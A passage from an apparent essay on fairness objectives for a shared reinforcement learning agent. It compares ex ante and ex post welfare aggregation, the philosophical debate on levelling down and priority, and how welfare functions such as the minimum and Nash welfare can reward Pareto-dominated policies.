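Repetition makes this fault less serious. If the agent tosses the coin 100 times and adds up the rewards, each user expects 50 and usually ends up within 10 of that. The expected geometric mean is then about 49.75, close to the ex ante score of 50. Peng and colleagues, who prefer the ex post order, accept that the ex ante order makes sense for repeated decisions. The choice of order matters most when a single random event decides much of what each user gets, as the yearly toss does.

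Ex post scores also ignore how chances are distributed. The yearly toss scores the same as always giving the salesperson priority, because (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good outcomes, even though only the toss gives the accountant a chance of priority. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) considers doctors who can cure only one of two patients, Jack and Jill. The one they cure will live to 80, and the other will die at 40. Parfit argues that the doctors should toss a coin if they have time, because this gives both patients a life expectancy of 60 and the doctors have no reason not to. A concave ex ante objective supports the toss, since (60, 60) scores higher than (80, 40).

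### Why no rule avoids both faults

Two plausible conditions support different orders. State dominance requires that an option be better if its outcome is better however chance turns out. Ex ante Pareto requires that two options be equally good if each person's prospects are equally good under both, and that one option be better if it gives someone better prospects and nobody worse ones. For now, we measure how good a person's prospects are by their expected well-being.

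The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that no rule can meet both conditions if it also obeys the Pigou-Dalton principle. The running example illustrates the conflict when the alternative to the yearly toss is a guaranteed (5, 5). Moving 4 units from the better-off person to the worse-off one turns either outcome of the toss into (5, 5), so by Pigou-Dalton (5, 5) is better than both outcomes. State dominance then makes the guaranteed option better than the toss. But each person expects 5 from either option, so ex ante Pareto makes the two options equally good.

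The conflict gets worse if the certain option gives both people slightly less than 5. Under a continuous ranking, it is still better than (9, 1) and (1, 9) if the reduction is small enough, so state dominance favours it even though both people expect less from it. With square roots, this holds until the certain option falls to (4, 4), and with Nash welfare until it falls to (3, 3). These are the equally distributed equivalents of P = (9, 1) at α = 0.5 and α = 1.

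The plain sum avoids the conflict because it counts (5, 5), (9, 1) and (1, 9) as equally good. John Harsanyi turned this into an argument for utilitarianism. His aggregation theorem uses a stronger condition than state dominance: each outcome has a score, and the ranking of risky options follows their average scores. Take any two lists of well-being, x and y. A fair toss between them gives everyone the same expected well-being as the average of the two lists would for certain. By ex ante Pareto, the toss and the average are equally good, so

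$$W\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right) = \frac{W(x) + W(y)}{2}$$

A continuous function that satisfies this equation for every pair of lists can't curve, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Anonymity makes the weights equal and the Pareto principle makes them positive, which leaves only the utilitarian ranking.

Prioritarians can reply that every view that favours equalising transfers has the same drawback, and that utilitarians avoid it only by denying the judgement that (5, 5) is better than (9, 1). Anyone who trusts that judgement more than ex ante Pareto can reject ex ante Pareto instead.

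Parfit gives an example with two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is at 10 and the other at 80, and nobody knows which. We can either raise the badly off person to 20 or raise the well-off person to 91. Helping the well-off person gives each of them an expected level of 50.5, against 50 for helping the badly off person. Parfit would still help the badly off person. Helping the well-off person is better in expectation for both, but we know it would actually be worse for the one in greater need, and it makes no moral difference that we don't know who that is.

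This is a good answer when one person's good luck is another's bad luck, because someone is then sure to benefit from the cautious choice. It is less clearly right when everyone shares the same luck.

### Averaging the equally distributed equivalents

A compromise is to replace each outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then average these levels over chance. Suppose two users can both have 4 for certain, or toss a coin for either (1, 1) or (9, 9). An agent that maximises the expected sum of logarithms chooses the certain option, which scores 2.77 against 2.20 for the coin. An agent that follows the compromise tosses the coin, because the average equivalent is 5 for the coin and 4 for the certain option, and the coin also gives each user a higher expected amount.

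This compromise satisfies state dominance. It also satisfies ex ante Pareto when everyone is certain to end up at the same level as everyone else, but not otherwise. In the yearly toss, where luck creates inequality, it gives the same result as the ordinary ex post rule.

The example shows that a designer who chooses the ex post order must also choose the exact form of the score. The sum of logarithms and the geometric mean rank outcomes that involve no chance identically, but they can rank gambles differently. Fan and colleagues define their objective with the geometric mean, so it is a version of the compromise. Expected generalized Gini welfare is also a version of it if the weights add up to one.

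The drawback is that the returns of people whom the choice can't affect may change which option scores higher. Suppose the accountant can have 4.5 for certain or toss a coin for 1 or 9, and the only other user is a lawyer whose return doesn't depend on the choice. If the lawyer always has 4, the certain option has the higher average geometric mean, 4.24 against 4 for the toss. If the lawyer instead has 1 whenever the toss would give the accountant 1, and 9 whenever it would give the accountant 9, the toss scores higher, with 5 against 4.24.

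The table sets out the properties of each rule, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It assumes that expected well-being measures people's prospects.

| Rule | Equalising transfers improve outcomes | State dominance | Ex ante Pareto | Can ignore people sure to be unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of well-being | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concave transform, ex post | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
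| Concave transform, ex ante | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average equivalent | Yes | Yes | Only if all share the same fate | No |

### If expected well-being is the wrong measure

Reinforcement learning builds that assumption into its definition of a return as an expected total. Philosophers call this assumption the Bernoulli axiom, and some reject it because a possible loss may matter more than an equally likely gain of the same size, as it does for the cautious chooser behind the veil of ignorance.

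This would change the verdict on Fan and colleagues' example. Suppose the right measure of a person's prospects is the expected square root of their well-being. The coin is then worth 0.5 to each user, and the certain policy is worth $\sqrt{0.5-\varepsilon}$, which is higher whenever ε is below 0.25. The ex post square-root objective selects the certain policy in exactly those cases, so it no longer selects a policy that gives users worse prospects.

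In general, if the same curve measures people's prospects and sets priority, the ex post rule satisfies every condition in the table, and the plain sum violates ex ante Pareto. If the two curves differ and the one for prospects isn't a straight line, both rules violate ex ante Pareto. Someone who derives prioritarianism from Harsanyi's theorem and rejects the Bernoulli axiom would use the same curve for both. The strength of priority would then depend on how bad risk is for each person, so a designer couldn't choose α on moral grounds alone.

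### One patient or two

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object to the ex post rule with a case that involves only one person. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and doctors must treat her before they know which. The numbers are her levels of well-being:

| Treatment | If severe | If slight | Expected well-being | Expected square root |
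|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

An ex post prioritarian who uses a square-root transform would choose the treatment for the severe impairment, even though the other treatment has a higher expected benefit for Anandi and the decision affects nobody else. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that prioritarians take a principle that suits only conflicts between people and apply it to a single person.

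They then split the case between two people. Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. Treating Bernard raises him from 2 to 4, and treating Chimwala raises her from 7 to 10. The square roots sum to 4.646 if the doctors treat Bernard and 4.576 if they treat Chimwala. These sums are twice Anandi's scores, so an ex post prioritarian who treats Bernard must also treat Anandi for the severe impairment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the cases differ morally. Anandi's risk of a worse result comes with her own chance of a better one, whereas if the doctors treat Chimwala, Bernard loses out for someone else's benefit. They argue that the ex post rule ignores the separateness of persons because it gives no independent weight to these competing claims.

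The ex ante rule and the average equivalent both avoid the objection about Anandi, because with one person they rank options by expected well-being. Some defenders of the ex post rule restrict it to conflicts between people, so that it doesn't apply to Anandi. Others accept the result and argue that a benefit of a given size is more urgent in a future where the same person is badly off. Prioritarians can answer the objection about competing claims by saying that their view does compare claims, and that Bernard's is stronger because he is worse off.

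Nils Holtug argues that only the actual outcome determines which choice is right, so the right treatment for Anandi is the one for the impairment she will develop. This removes any conflict between morality and her own interests. But the doctors can't apply this criterion until they know which impairment that is, and a training objective has to rank policies under similar uncertainty.

Parfit replies by comparing Tom's situation with and without Ted. Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80 in both cases, and each option would affect him the same way in one case as in the other. Otsuka agrees that when the choice also affects Ted, we should help whoever is badly off. If we helped the well-off person instead and Tom turned out to be at 10, Tom would have a justified complaint. Parfit asks why the same complaint would not be justified when Ted is absent.

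One possible reply is that with both men present, somebody is certain to be badly off. Parfit answers that if an effect is good enough to justify an act when it is certain, an even chance of the same effect should also justify the act when the alternative is equally uncertain. The table shows which option each rule selects in three versions of the case, using square roots and ignoring everyone else:

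| Who is affected | Ex ante | Ex post | Average equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom and Ted, one at 10 and one at 80 | 80 to 91 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 |
| Tom and Ted, both at 10 or both at 80 | 80 to 91 | 10 to 20 | 80 to 91 |
| Tom alone, at 10 or at 80 | 80 to 91 | 10 to 20 | 80 to 91 |

Parfit would raise the person at 10 in all three cases. The average equivalent fits the distinction Otsuka and Voorhoeve draw between the first case and the last. They object to the prioritarian reason for doing as Parfit suggests for Tom alone, but they do not claim that doing so would be wrong all things considered, because it could also reduce the inequality between Tom and the rest of the population.

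Parfit also distinguishes between choosing for people and letting them choose. If a patient is unconscious and their wishes are unknown, doctors may be right to avoid risks that the patient could reasonably have taken. If the patient is awake and asks for the riskier treatment, the doctors should respect that choice. An agent that can ask its users how much risk they want to take therefore has less reason to impose its designer's caution on them.

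### Giving weight to outcomes and prospects

Otsuka and Voorhoeve also claim that possible gains and losses should carry different weight when they fall to different people rather than to one person. Parfit tests this claim with two cases. In the first, Jack can have a treatment that would certainly let him live to 70, or a riskier one with equal chances of letting him live to 60 or 90. The riskier treatment raises his life expectancy to 75, and a moderate prioritarian could accept it. In the second, doctors must give Jack and Jill the same treatment. One treatment lets both live to 70. The other has equal chances of letting Jack live to 60 and Jill to 70, or Jack to 70 and Jill to 90. The riskier treatment now lowers Jack's life expectancy to 65 and raises Jill's to 80.

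Parfit agrees that the gamble may be right in the first version and wrong in the second. But he thinks prioritarians can explain the difference by giving priority both to people who are badly off and to people whose expected well-being is low. Jack's prospects are worse in the second version, and that counts against the gamble.

A designer could approximate this view by averaging the ex post and ex ante scores. With square roots and equal weights, the coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 1.21, and the certain policy beats it only if ε is below about 0.136. The combined objective also ranks the yearly toss higher than always favouring the salesperson. It still violates both ex ante Pareto and state dominance, though in fewer cases than the pure rules.

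### What each order costs to learn

The ex post objective is much harder to maximise. Fan and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the best. This holds even when the environment is deterministic and fully known. Their proof uses an agent that hands out items one at a time, each to a single user, where users value the items differently. Finding a good policy for this agent means finding a good division of indivisible goods, which computer scientists already knew to be hard.

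An ex ante agent can allocate each item by lottery, and a 50% chance of an item counts as half of it. This makes the goods divisible and the problem easy to solve. Cousins and colleagues prove that planning takes polynomial time for any concave welfare function with a bounded slope. Generalized Gini welfare meets this condition, but the geometric mean doesn't if returns can reach zero, because its slope is unbounded there. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work that solves the ex ante problem efficiently for Nash welfare. However, the lotteries also allow an ex ante agent to accept unequal outcomes.

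Maximizing expected welfare can also require the agent to remember past rewards. In a second example from Fan and colleagues, chance gives one unit to one of n users, and the agent then chooses one user to leave out and gives a unit to everyone else. If it remembers who received the first unit, it can leave that person out, and everyone ends up with 1. Without a record it has to guess, and its expected Nash welfare is only 1/n. With ten users, a random guess leaves one user with 0 and another with 2 nine times out of ten. Each user's expected total is still 1, so the ex ante score is perfect. This fits Siddique and colleagues' earlier proof that an ex ante agent doesn't need a record.

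To supply the memory, Fan and colleagues modified Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward from each action. Their version stores a separate estimate for each user, adds the reward that user has already received, and picks the action with the highest welfare for the combined totals. In a simulated taxi service and a resource-gathering task, it achieved the highest average Nash welfare of the methods they compared. In the taxi task, it also had higher Nash welfare and higher average reward than a version that ignored past rewards. The estimates provably settle, but not necessarily on the best policy, and they settled more slowly with more users.

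Peng and colleagues give a method with a stronger guarantee. They prove that the best ex post decision depends only on the current state, the rewards so far and the time left. Their algorithm rounds past rewards to a grid and works backwards from the final step. For smooth welfare functions, a fine enough grid makes the resulting policy as close to optimal as the designer wants.

The grid grows exponentially with the number of users. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, it has about 10,000 combinations of past rewards for two users and 10 billion for five. In a taxi task with five queues of passengers, the method reached a Nash welfare of 2.31, compared with 1.18 for Fan and colleagues' method and zero for the other three. With two queues, though, a simpler method that alternated between queues achieved a higher minimum, 4.07 against 3.00, perhaps because the grid was coarse. The test environments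 were deterministic, so the results show the value of memory but not how the agents would handle random outcomes.

Ex ante learning has difficulties too. Cousins and colleagues show that a standard procedure, which repeatedly improves the policy on the assumption that future behaviour will stay the same, can oscillate forever. If the current policy always serves the first user, the procedure switches entirely to the second, and then back again. The best policy also depends on where the agent starts, so no single action is fair or unfair by itself. For example, if the first user begins 3 units ahead and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent should serve that user only about a third of the time to equalise expected returns.

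### What recent papers choose

Recent papers use both orders. Peng and colleagues chose the ex post order in 2025 because a policy can be optimal ex ante and still score zero in every run. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is ex ante, since it applies the minimum, generalized Gini welfare and Nash welfare to agents' expected returns. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is also ex ante, and converts the alpha-fair score into its equally distributed equivalent to normalise it. This conversion doesn't change how an ex ante objective ranks policies, but in an ex post objective it would produce the compromise rule.

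In August 2026, Siddique and colleagues argued against Fan and colleagues' approach. They wrote that maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that an agent should instead maximise the welfare of expected returns. Nonlinearity explains why the two objectives differ, but it doesn't favour either. Fan and colleagues want each run to be fair, whereas the ex ante objective makes people's expected returns fair.

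The training signal, the generalized Gini welfare that each action adds, is ex post. Over a whole run, these additions sum to the final welfare score minus the starting score, so the agent learns to value expected welfare. The evaluation of the trained agents is ex ante, because it averages the returns first and then applies the welfare function.

The two measures agree if the same user is always behind, but they can conflict if luck decides who falls behind. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for the worse-off user and 0.3 for the better-off user, and the choice is between 0.45 each for certain and a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The certain option scores higher on the training signal, 0.45 to 0.30, but the coin toss scores higher on the evaluation, 0.50 to 0.45.

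## Whether obeying the Pareto principle answers the levelling-down objection

An agent that maximises a Pareto-monotone function never prefers R = (1, 1) to P = (9, 1). This doesn't settle the levelling-down objection, which concerns the reasons for a ranking. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself can rank P first but must still say that R is better in one respect, because R has no inequality. A designer can calculate how a formula ranks P and R, but whether the reasons for the formula are sound is a moral question, and philosophers disagree about how far the Pareto principle helps to answer it.

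### Strong and moderate egalitarians

In 1997, Parfit compared an outcome in which everyone is at the same level with one in which some people are at that level and the rest are better off. Strong egalitarians believe the inequality can make the second outcome worse overall, even though it is worse for nobody. Moderate egalitarians believe the extra benefits always outweigh the inequality, so their overall verdicts obey the strong Pareto principle.

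Parfit's figures, in the first two columns below, show that moderates can attach considerable importance to equality, although critics often assume otherwise. The last column applies the range penalty with λ = 0.4, treating each half of the population as one person.

| Half the people | Other half | Mean | Gap | Mean − 0.4 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 110 |
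| 70 | 200 | 135 | 130 | 83 |

Moderates must rank (100, 200) above (100, 100). But they can still give equality substantial weight by ranking (70, 200) below (100, 100), even though the mean of (70, 200) is 35 higher. With the range penalty, any λ between about 0.27 and 0.5 gives both rankings.

At λ = 0.4, the penalized score also ranks P above R, by 1.8 to 1. The objection still applies if the designer chose the penalty because inequality is bad in itself. Moving from P to R lowers the mean by 4 and removes a penalty of 3.2, so the designer has to accept that harming the salesperson brought an improvement worth 3.2, even though the loss outweighs it. A prioritarian who adds up square roots doesn't have to accept this, because no part of that score improves when the salesperson's contribution falls from 3 to 1 and the accountant's stays at 1.

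*The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality* (Gustafsson, 2020) describes the objection as a standard one against theories that value only equality, and points out that most egalitarians value other things too. Some of these moderates conclude that they don't need to answer the objection, because a moral theory should be judged only by its overall verdicts. In 2012, Parfit replied that we should also reject theories that make implausible claims about which facts make outcomes better or worse. Suppose a theory held that the suffering of left-handed people is in one respect good, but that other considerations always outweigh this. It would be a bad theory even if its overall verdicts were perfect.

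In Parfit's example, some people see well and others are partly blind. Moderates have to say that it would be better in one way if everyone became completely blind. Parfit thought this objection had considerable force but was not decisive, because the claim is not absurd.

Parfit objected to only some of the losses that equality might require. In another of his examples, all children are born as twins, one of whom is blind, and surgeons move one eye from each sighted twin to the blind one. Parfit was inclined to think this policy justified, and thought it clearly better in one way for everyone to have one eye than for half to have none. The transplants benefit the blind twins, whereas nobody would benefit if the sighted twins just lost their eyes.

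Egalitarians might answer that inequality is always bad for the people who are worse off, so levelling down does benefit someone. Parfit asks us to imagine Europe and America before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. On the egalitarians' view, a disaster in America would have benefited worse-off Europeans, although they didn't know America existed. The answer also fails when levelling down leaves everyone worse off overall, as universal blindness would.

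Another option is to treat inequality as an injustice that people commit rather than as bad in itself, a view Parfit called deontic egalitarianism. The worse off may then have a claim to be raised to the level of others but not to have others brought down. Deontic egalitarians have no grounds to object to inequalities that nobody caused. This limitation matters less for a shared agent, since its designer is responsible for how it divides its time.

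### Whether the objection depends on a general principle

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that the objection gets most of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan. It holds that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone in some respect. If the Slogan is true, R cannot be better than P in any way, but Temkin thinks the Slogan is false.

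His first counterexample is a version of Parfit's non-identity problem. One generation can use up natural resources and have children now, or conserve resources and have children a few years later. The later children would be different people with better lives. If the generation uses up the resources, the parents gain, and their children would otherwise never have existed. Nobody is worse off than they would have been, yet most people think this is the worse choice.

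Defenders of the Slogan could restrict it to choices that don't affect who exists. Temkin therefore offers an example with a fixed population. In one afterlife, the wickedest sinners fare better than the saints. In another, the saints fare just as well as in the first but the sinners fare much worse, and both groups get what they deserve. The first afterlife is worse for nobody, but Temkin thinks it is worse in one respect because it is unjust.

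John Broome replies that the injustice is bad for the saints. Temkin doubts this, since the saints might not know that the sinners exist. He also imagines an afterlife with only sinners, who fare better than even saints would deserve. Broome sees no injustice there because he thinks desert concerns only how people fare relative to one another. Temkin thinks it also concerns absolute levels, and points out that we object to excessive punishment even when worse criminals receive even more.

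If outcomes can be unjust without being worse for anyone, they might also be unfair without being worse for anyone. Temkin accepts the implication that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, though he doesn't think blinding everyone would be better overall.

Parfit agrees that an outcome can be better in some way without benefiting anyone, for instance because someone has kept a promise. He thinks that the levelling-down objection is more plausible than the Slogan and that it doesn't depend on the Slogan. Temkin answers that without the Slogan, the objection is only an assertion that equality has no value of its own. But Temkin's judgement about the sinners doesn't rest on a general principle either. His examples remove one argument against the intrinsic value of equality but don't show that equality has such value, so the dispute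 depends on our judgements about cases like universal blindness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies to Temkin that Nils Holtug offers prioritarians. One is that levelling down shows that egalitarians have misdescribed what we care about, whether or not the Slogan is true. Suppose four people could have welfare levels of (1, 1, 5, 5) or (3, 7, 10, 15). Calling the first outcome better in one respect seems to ignore the worse off, who are much worse off in it.

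Whether the first outcome is more equal depends on how we measure inequality. The gaps between all pairs add up to 16 in the first outcome and 39 in the second, so the first is more equal by this measure. But the Gini index, which divides by the mean, is 0.33 for the first and 0.28 for the second. An egalitarian who uses this index can deny that the first outcome is better in any respect. This reply doesn't work for (1, 1, 1, 1), which has no inequality by any measure.

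Holtug's other reply is to widen the Slogan to include the interests of people who would exist in only one outcome. If existing can be better for someone than never existing, conserving resources is better for the children who would then be born. The wider principle can therefore explain why using up the resources is worse, and it still implies that levelling down is not better in any respect. It doesn't answer the example of the sinners, because the same people exist in both afterlives.

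### Whether prioritarians face the same objection

*Equality, Priority and Person-Affecting Value* (Persson 2001) examines Parfit's proposal that people who accept the objection should give priority to the worse off instead. Persson has argued in several ways that this doesn't avoid the problem. In the version that Temkin restates, the shared agent can give one more unit to either the salesperson or the accountant. Both would benefit equally from it, but a prioritarian thinks the outcome is better if the accountant gets it. Since the benefit is the same either way, prioritarians also believe in a kind of value that goes beyond what is good for people.

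This is a problem for prioritarians who think that outcomes improve only to the extent that people benefit, but not for those who hold only that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless someone benefits. The second view allows some benefits to count for more than others. Temkin grants that prioritarianism, strictly speaking, avoids the levelling-down objection.

Persson also argues that levelling down raises the average moral value of the remaining benefits, because it removes the benefits that matter least. With square roots, P has a moral value of 4 spread over 10 units of well-being, or 0.4 per unit. R has a value of 2 spread over 2 units, or 1 per unit. R is therefore better by this average, which uses the prioritarian's own weights.

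Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, replies that prioritarians care about the total moral value of benefits and don't value the average for its own sake. Levelling down might raise the average, but this is no more a problem for them than if it raised the percentage of people who like scrambled eggs. Porter (2011), in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*, finds that Persson's argument assumes that anyone indifferent to changes in the average must also be indifferent to changes in the overall value. This assumption is hard to accept because the move from P to R raises the average but halves the total.

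Campbell Brown's argument, which Weber also discusses, is harder to dismiss. Brown proposes that one outcome is better than another in some respect if it would be better overall were the two to differ only in that respect. Prioritarians think (5, 5) is better than (9, 1), which has the same total but is less equal, so by Brown's test they must agree that R is better than P in respect of equality. Weber answers that equality has no value of its own for prioritarians, so R isn't better in their terms. This answer relies on prioritarians' reasons for their ranking, because the ranking would be the same if they did value equality.

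*In defense of priority (and equality)* argues in its abstract that prioritarians cannot use the levelling-down objection because they too must reject the principle of personal good, according to which what is better for some people and worse for nobody is better. Parfit points out that this principle cannot conflict with prioritarianism when outcomes are certain. The conflict arises only under uncertainty, where ex post prioritarians violate ex ante Pareto.

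Weber does find one way for prioritarians to end up levelling down, which is to define priority carelessly. Suppose someone multiplies each person's whole gain or loss by a weight based on that person's starting level, here one divided by the level. Weber's example uses groups of people, but the salesperson and the accountant are enough:

| Change | Weighted change for salesperson | Weighted change for accountant | Sum |
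|---|---|---|---|
| From (9, 1) to (0.5, 3) | −8.5 × 1/9 = −0.94 | 2 × 1 = 2.00 | 1.06 |
| From (0.5, 3) to (1, 1) | 0.5 × 2 = 1.00 | −2 × 1/3 = −0.67 | 0.33 |

Both changes look like improvements, yet together they turn P into R. Both lower the sum of logarithms, because the product of the returns falls from 9 to 1.5 and then to 1. The two assessments differ because a concave curve lowers a person's weight gradually as they gain. Training methods that weight people by the slope at their current returns are therefore reliable only for small changes in policy.

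### A Pareto argument against both views

*Against Equality and Priority* (Huemer 2012) uses a version of the Pareto principle as a premise against both egalitarians and prioritarians, so obeying the principle is no defence. The argument compares three worlds, with a million people in each group. The last two columns give the sum of square roots and the equally distributed equivalent.

| World | First group | Second group | Total (millions) | Sum of square roots (millions) | Equivalent level |
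|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | Doesn't exist | 101 | 10.05 | 101 |
| A+ | 102 | 1 | 103 | 11.10 | 30.8 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 100 | 14.14 | 50 |

The argument has three steps:

1. A+ is better than A. It has a higher total, and everyone who would exist in either world would prefer it out of informed self-interest. A life at level 1 is still just worth living.
2. A is better than B. Both worlds are perfectly equal, and A has both a higher total and a higher average.
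3. An outcome that beats A must also beat anything that A beats, so A+ is better than B.

Egalitarians and prioritarians should disagree with this conclusion. A+ and B contain the same people, but in B a million of them are at 50 instead of 1, and total welfare is only 3 percent lower. If Huemer is right, even this trade isn't worth making, and benefits to the worse off count for no more than equal benefits to anyone else.

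An egalitarian could reject step 1 because A is perfectly equal and A+ is not. Huemer replies that the egalitarian would then be using equality to justify A, even though the worse-off group also has reason to prefer A+. This position is more surprising than anything in the levelling-down objection because it is about which world is better overall, not just in one respect.

Someone might also object that A+ cannot be better for people who don't exist in A, since they have no welfare level in A to compare. Huemer answers that A+ is at least no worse for them and is better for the people who do exist in A. He also thinks it reasonable to treat never existing like a life at level zero, since people with good lives can be glad they were born.

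A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's welfare accepts step 1 but rejects step 2, because B's score is higher than A's. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* describes an awkward consequence of this view, which is that a larger population with less total welfare can be better than a smaller one, even if everyone in the smaller population is equally well off and better off than anyone in the larger one. Huemer adds that eight theories of population ethics, including total and average utilitarianism, rank A above B. In Huemer's view, rejecting step 2 merely because it conflicts with prioritarianism would assume the point in dispute.

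A prioritarian who compares equivalent levels accepts step 2 and rejects step 1 instead. The equivalent level is 30.8 in A+ and 101 in A, so on this view it would be much better if the second group had never existed. Summing square roots and comparing equivalent levels both rank B above A+, and their rankings can differ only when the worlds have different numbers of people.

Temkin rejects step 3 partly on egalitarian grounds. Huemer defends it with the example of someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This person would pay a little for each trade and end up with the original item and less money.

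The argument seriously challenges anyone who finds its first two steps more obvious than the judgement that B is better than A+. Huemer thinks most people should find them more obvious, because people disagree about equality along political lines but don't divide that way over the first two steps. But a reader who has just compared a million lives at level 1 with the same lives at level 50 may be surer that B is better than A+ than of any judgement about worlds in which half the people never exist. For an agent with a fixed list of users, the relevant comparisons are like the one between A+ and B, where the same people exist in both.

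### What a formula leaves unsaid

Fleurbaey argues that we should separate the content of a ranking from the reasons for it, and questions the relevance of the distinction between egalitarians and prioritarians. By the decomposition theorem, an egalitarian can read a sum of square roots as the total minus a penalty for inequality, which is 2 for P and zero for R. Both the egalitarian and the prioritarian give P the higher score, but the egalitarian thinks R really is better by 2 in one respect, while the prioritarian sees the penalty as only a by-product of rearranging the formula.

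Fleurbaey also maintains that someone can both value equality and accept separability. Suppose the lawyer shares the agent with the salesperson and the accountant, and the objective is the sum of square roots. Moving from P to Q = (5, 3) lowers the total by 2. It reduces the inequality penalty by 1.89 if the lawyer is at 1 and by 1.70 if the lawyer is at 100. The size of this reduction depends on the lawyer's level but is always less than 2, so P scores higher than Q in both cases.

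We therefore cannot tell from a formula whether its designers valued equality or gave priority to the worse off. We can infer even less from a trained policy, since several formulas may select the same one. If we only need an agent that chooses well among known options for known users, the formula's ranking of those options is enough, and the levelling-down objection gives us no reason to change it.

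The reason matters when someone has to change the objective. Suppose users still find the results too unequal under a range penalty with λ = 0.4. A strong egalitarian designer, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, might raise λ to 0.6 and accept that R now ranks above P. A prioritarian would have to keep λ below 0.5, because at 0.5 the salesperson's gains stop counting.

The reason also affects how designers extend an objective to new cases. If the accountant leaves and the salesperson becomes the only user, an ex post prioritarian still has a reason to avoid risks that could leave the salesperson badly off. An egalitarian has that reason only if the salesperson's position relative to people outside the team matters. If better-off people elsewhere start using their own copies of the agent, an egalitarian may think their returns belong in the comparison, as Temkin's asteroid case suggests,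 but a prioritarian can leave them out. If the agent's decisions affect how many people there will be, designers who agree about every fixed group may still disagree about A and B.

Hausman (2015), in *Equality versus Priority: A Misleading Distinction*, suggests looking for a deeper reason than egalitarianism or prioritarianism provides. On this account, reducing inequalities in well-being matters because it serves a commitment to people's equal moral status. That commitment might lead someone to reason like a prioritarian in some cases but not in others, depending on the circumstances and what there is to distribute. A designer who holds this view would have to reconsider the welfare function whenever the agent took on a new kind of task, even if its users stayed the same.

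Reports about an agent can raise the levelling-down objection even when nobody changes the agent's objective. Suppose a company publishes the penalty separately as an unfairness score. When the agent slips from P to R, the score falls from 2 to 0, and the company announces that the agent has become fairer. An egalitarian can defend that announcement while regretting the change, but a prioritarian has to say that nothing got better, and should publish each user's return instead.

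## Testing a trained agent for levelling down

To test for levelling down, a designer looks for a policy that dominates the one the agent learned, meaning that it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The designer can't tell from a user's return alone whether the agent has harmed someone without helping anyone else. If the salesperson gets 3, the agent may have no way to raise that return without taking from the accountant, or it may be wasting hours that could help the salesperson without hurting anyone.

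If a welfare function is Pareto-monotone, no available policy dominates the one it scores highest. A trained agent can still end up with a dominated policy if the score is flat where the agent operates, training stops short of the best policy, the function's inputs don't measure how people fare, or the objective includes another term.

### Where the score stays flat

The minimum gives P = (9, 1) and R = (1, 1) the same score because only the lowest return counts. A generalized Gini rule with zero weight on the top rank has a similar fault. With weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the lists (9, 3, 1) and (3, 3, 1) both score 1.8.

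Nash welfare is the product of everyone's returns, so it is zero whenever anyone's return is zero, and (9, 0) scores the same as (1, 0). In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) list the Pareto principle among the conditions that Nash welfare satisfies, on the grounds that the product rises with each person's return, but this is true only when everyone else's return is positive.

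When two policies tie under the minimum, any other term in the training objective can tip the choice towards the wasteful one. Suppose the objective subtracts 0.01 for each unit of return the agent produces, as a mild penalty on activity. P then scores 0.90 and R scores 0.98, so training favours R. If the penalty represents a real expense, such as electricity, somebody benefits from the saving, and that person's return should be included in the list. If the penalty is there only to stabilise training, the salesperson loses 8 units and nobody benefits.

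A strictly increasing welfare function can also be too flat to outweigh such a penalty. At α = 2, the slope at a return of 9 is only about 0.012, so with a penalty of 0.02 per unit the agent would stop at a return of about 7.1.

The simplest repair for the minimum is to break ties for the highest minimum by choosing the policy with the highest total. This works if the designer knows the returns exactly, but noise in estimates might put the accountant's return at 0.99 under P and 1.00 under R, and then the tie-break would not apply. It is safer to give every rank a positive weight. Adding 0.05 times the total to the minimum gives P a score of 1.5 and R a score of 1.1. For two people, this is generalized Gini welfare with weights of 1.05 and 0.05, so it is Pareto-monotone, and one unit of return to the worse-off person counts as much as 21 units to the better-off person. Adding a larger share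 of the total protects better against noise but gives less priority to the worse off.

The usual fix for Nash welfare is an offset, a small constant added to each return before taking the logarithm. Fan and colleagues used one in their experiments to handle returns of zero. With an offset of 0.1, (9, 0) scores −0.09 and (1, 0) scores −2.21, so helping the first user again raises the agent's score.

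However, adding a constant offset to everyone's returns introduces a bias by weakening the priority for the worse off. *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations* (2021) interprets the offset as utility that everyone has before the agent hands anything out. Nash welfare ranks (3, 1) above (9, 0) without an offset, but below it with any offset above 0.6. The offset also makes the ranking depend on the units of each person's return, because multiplying one user's rewards by ten makes the same offset ten times smaller relative to those rewards.

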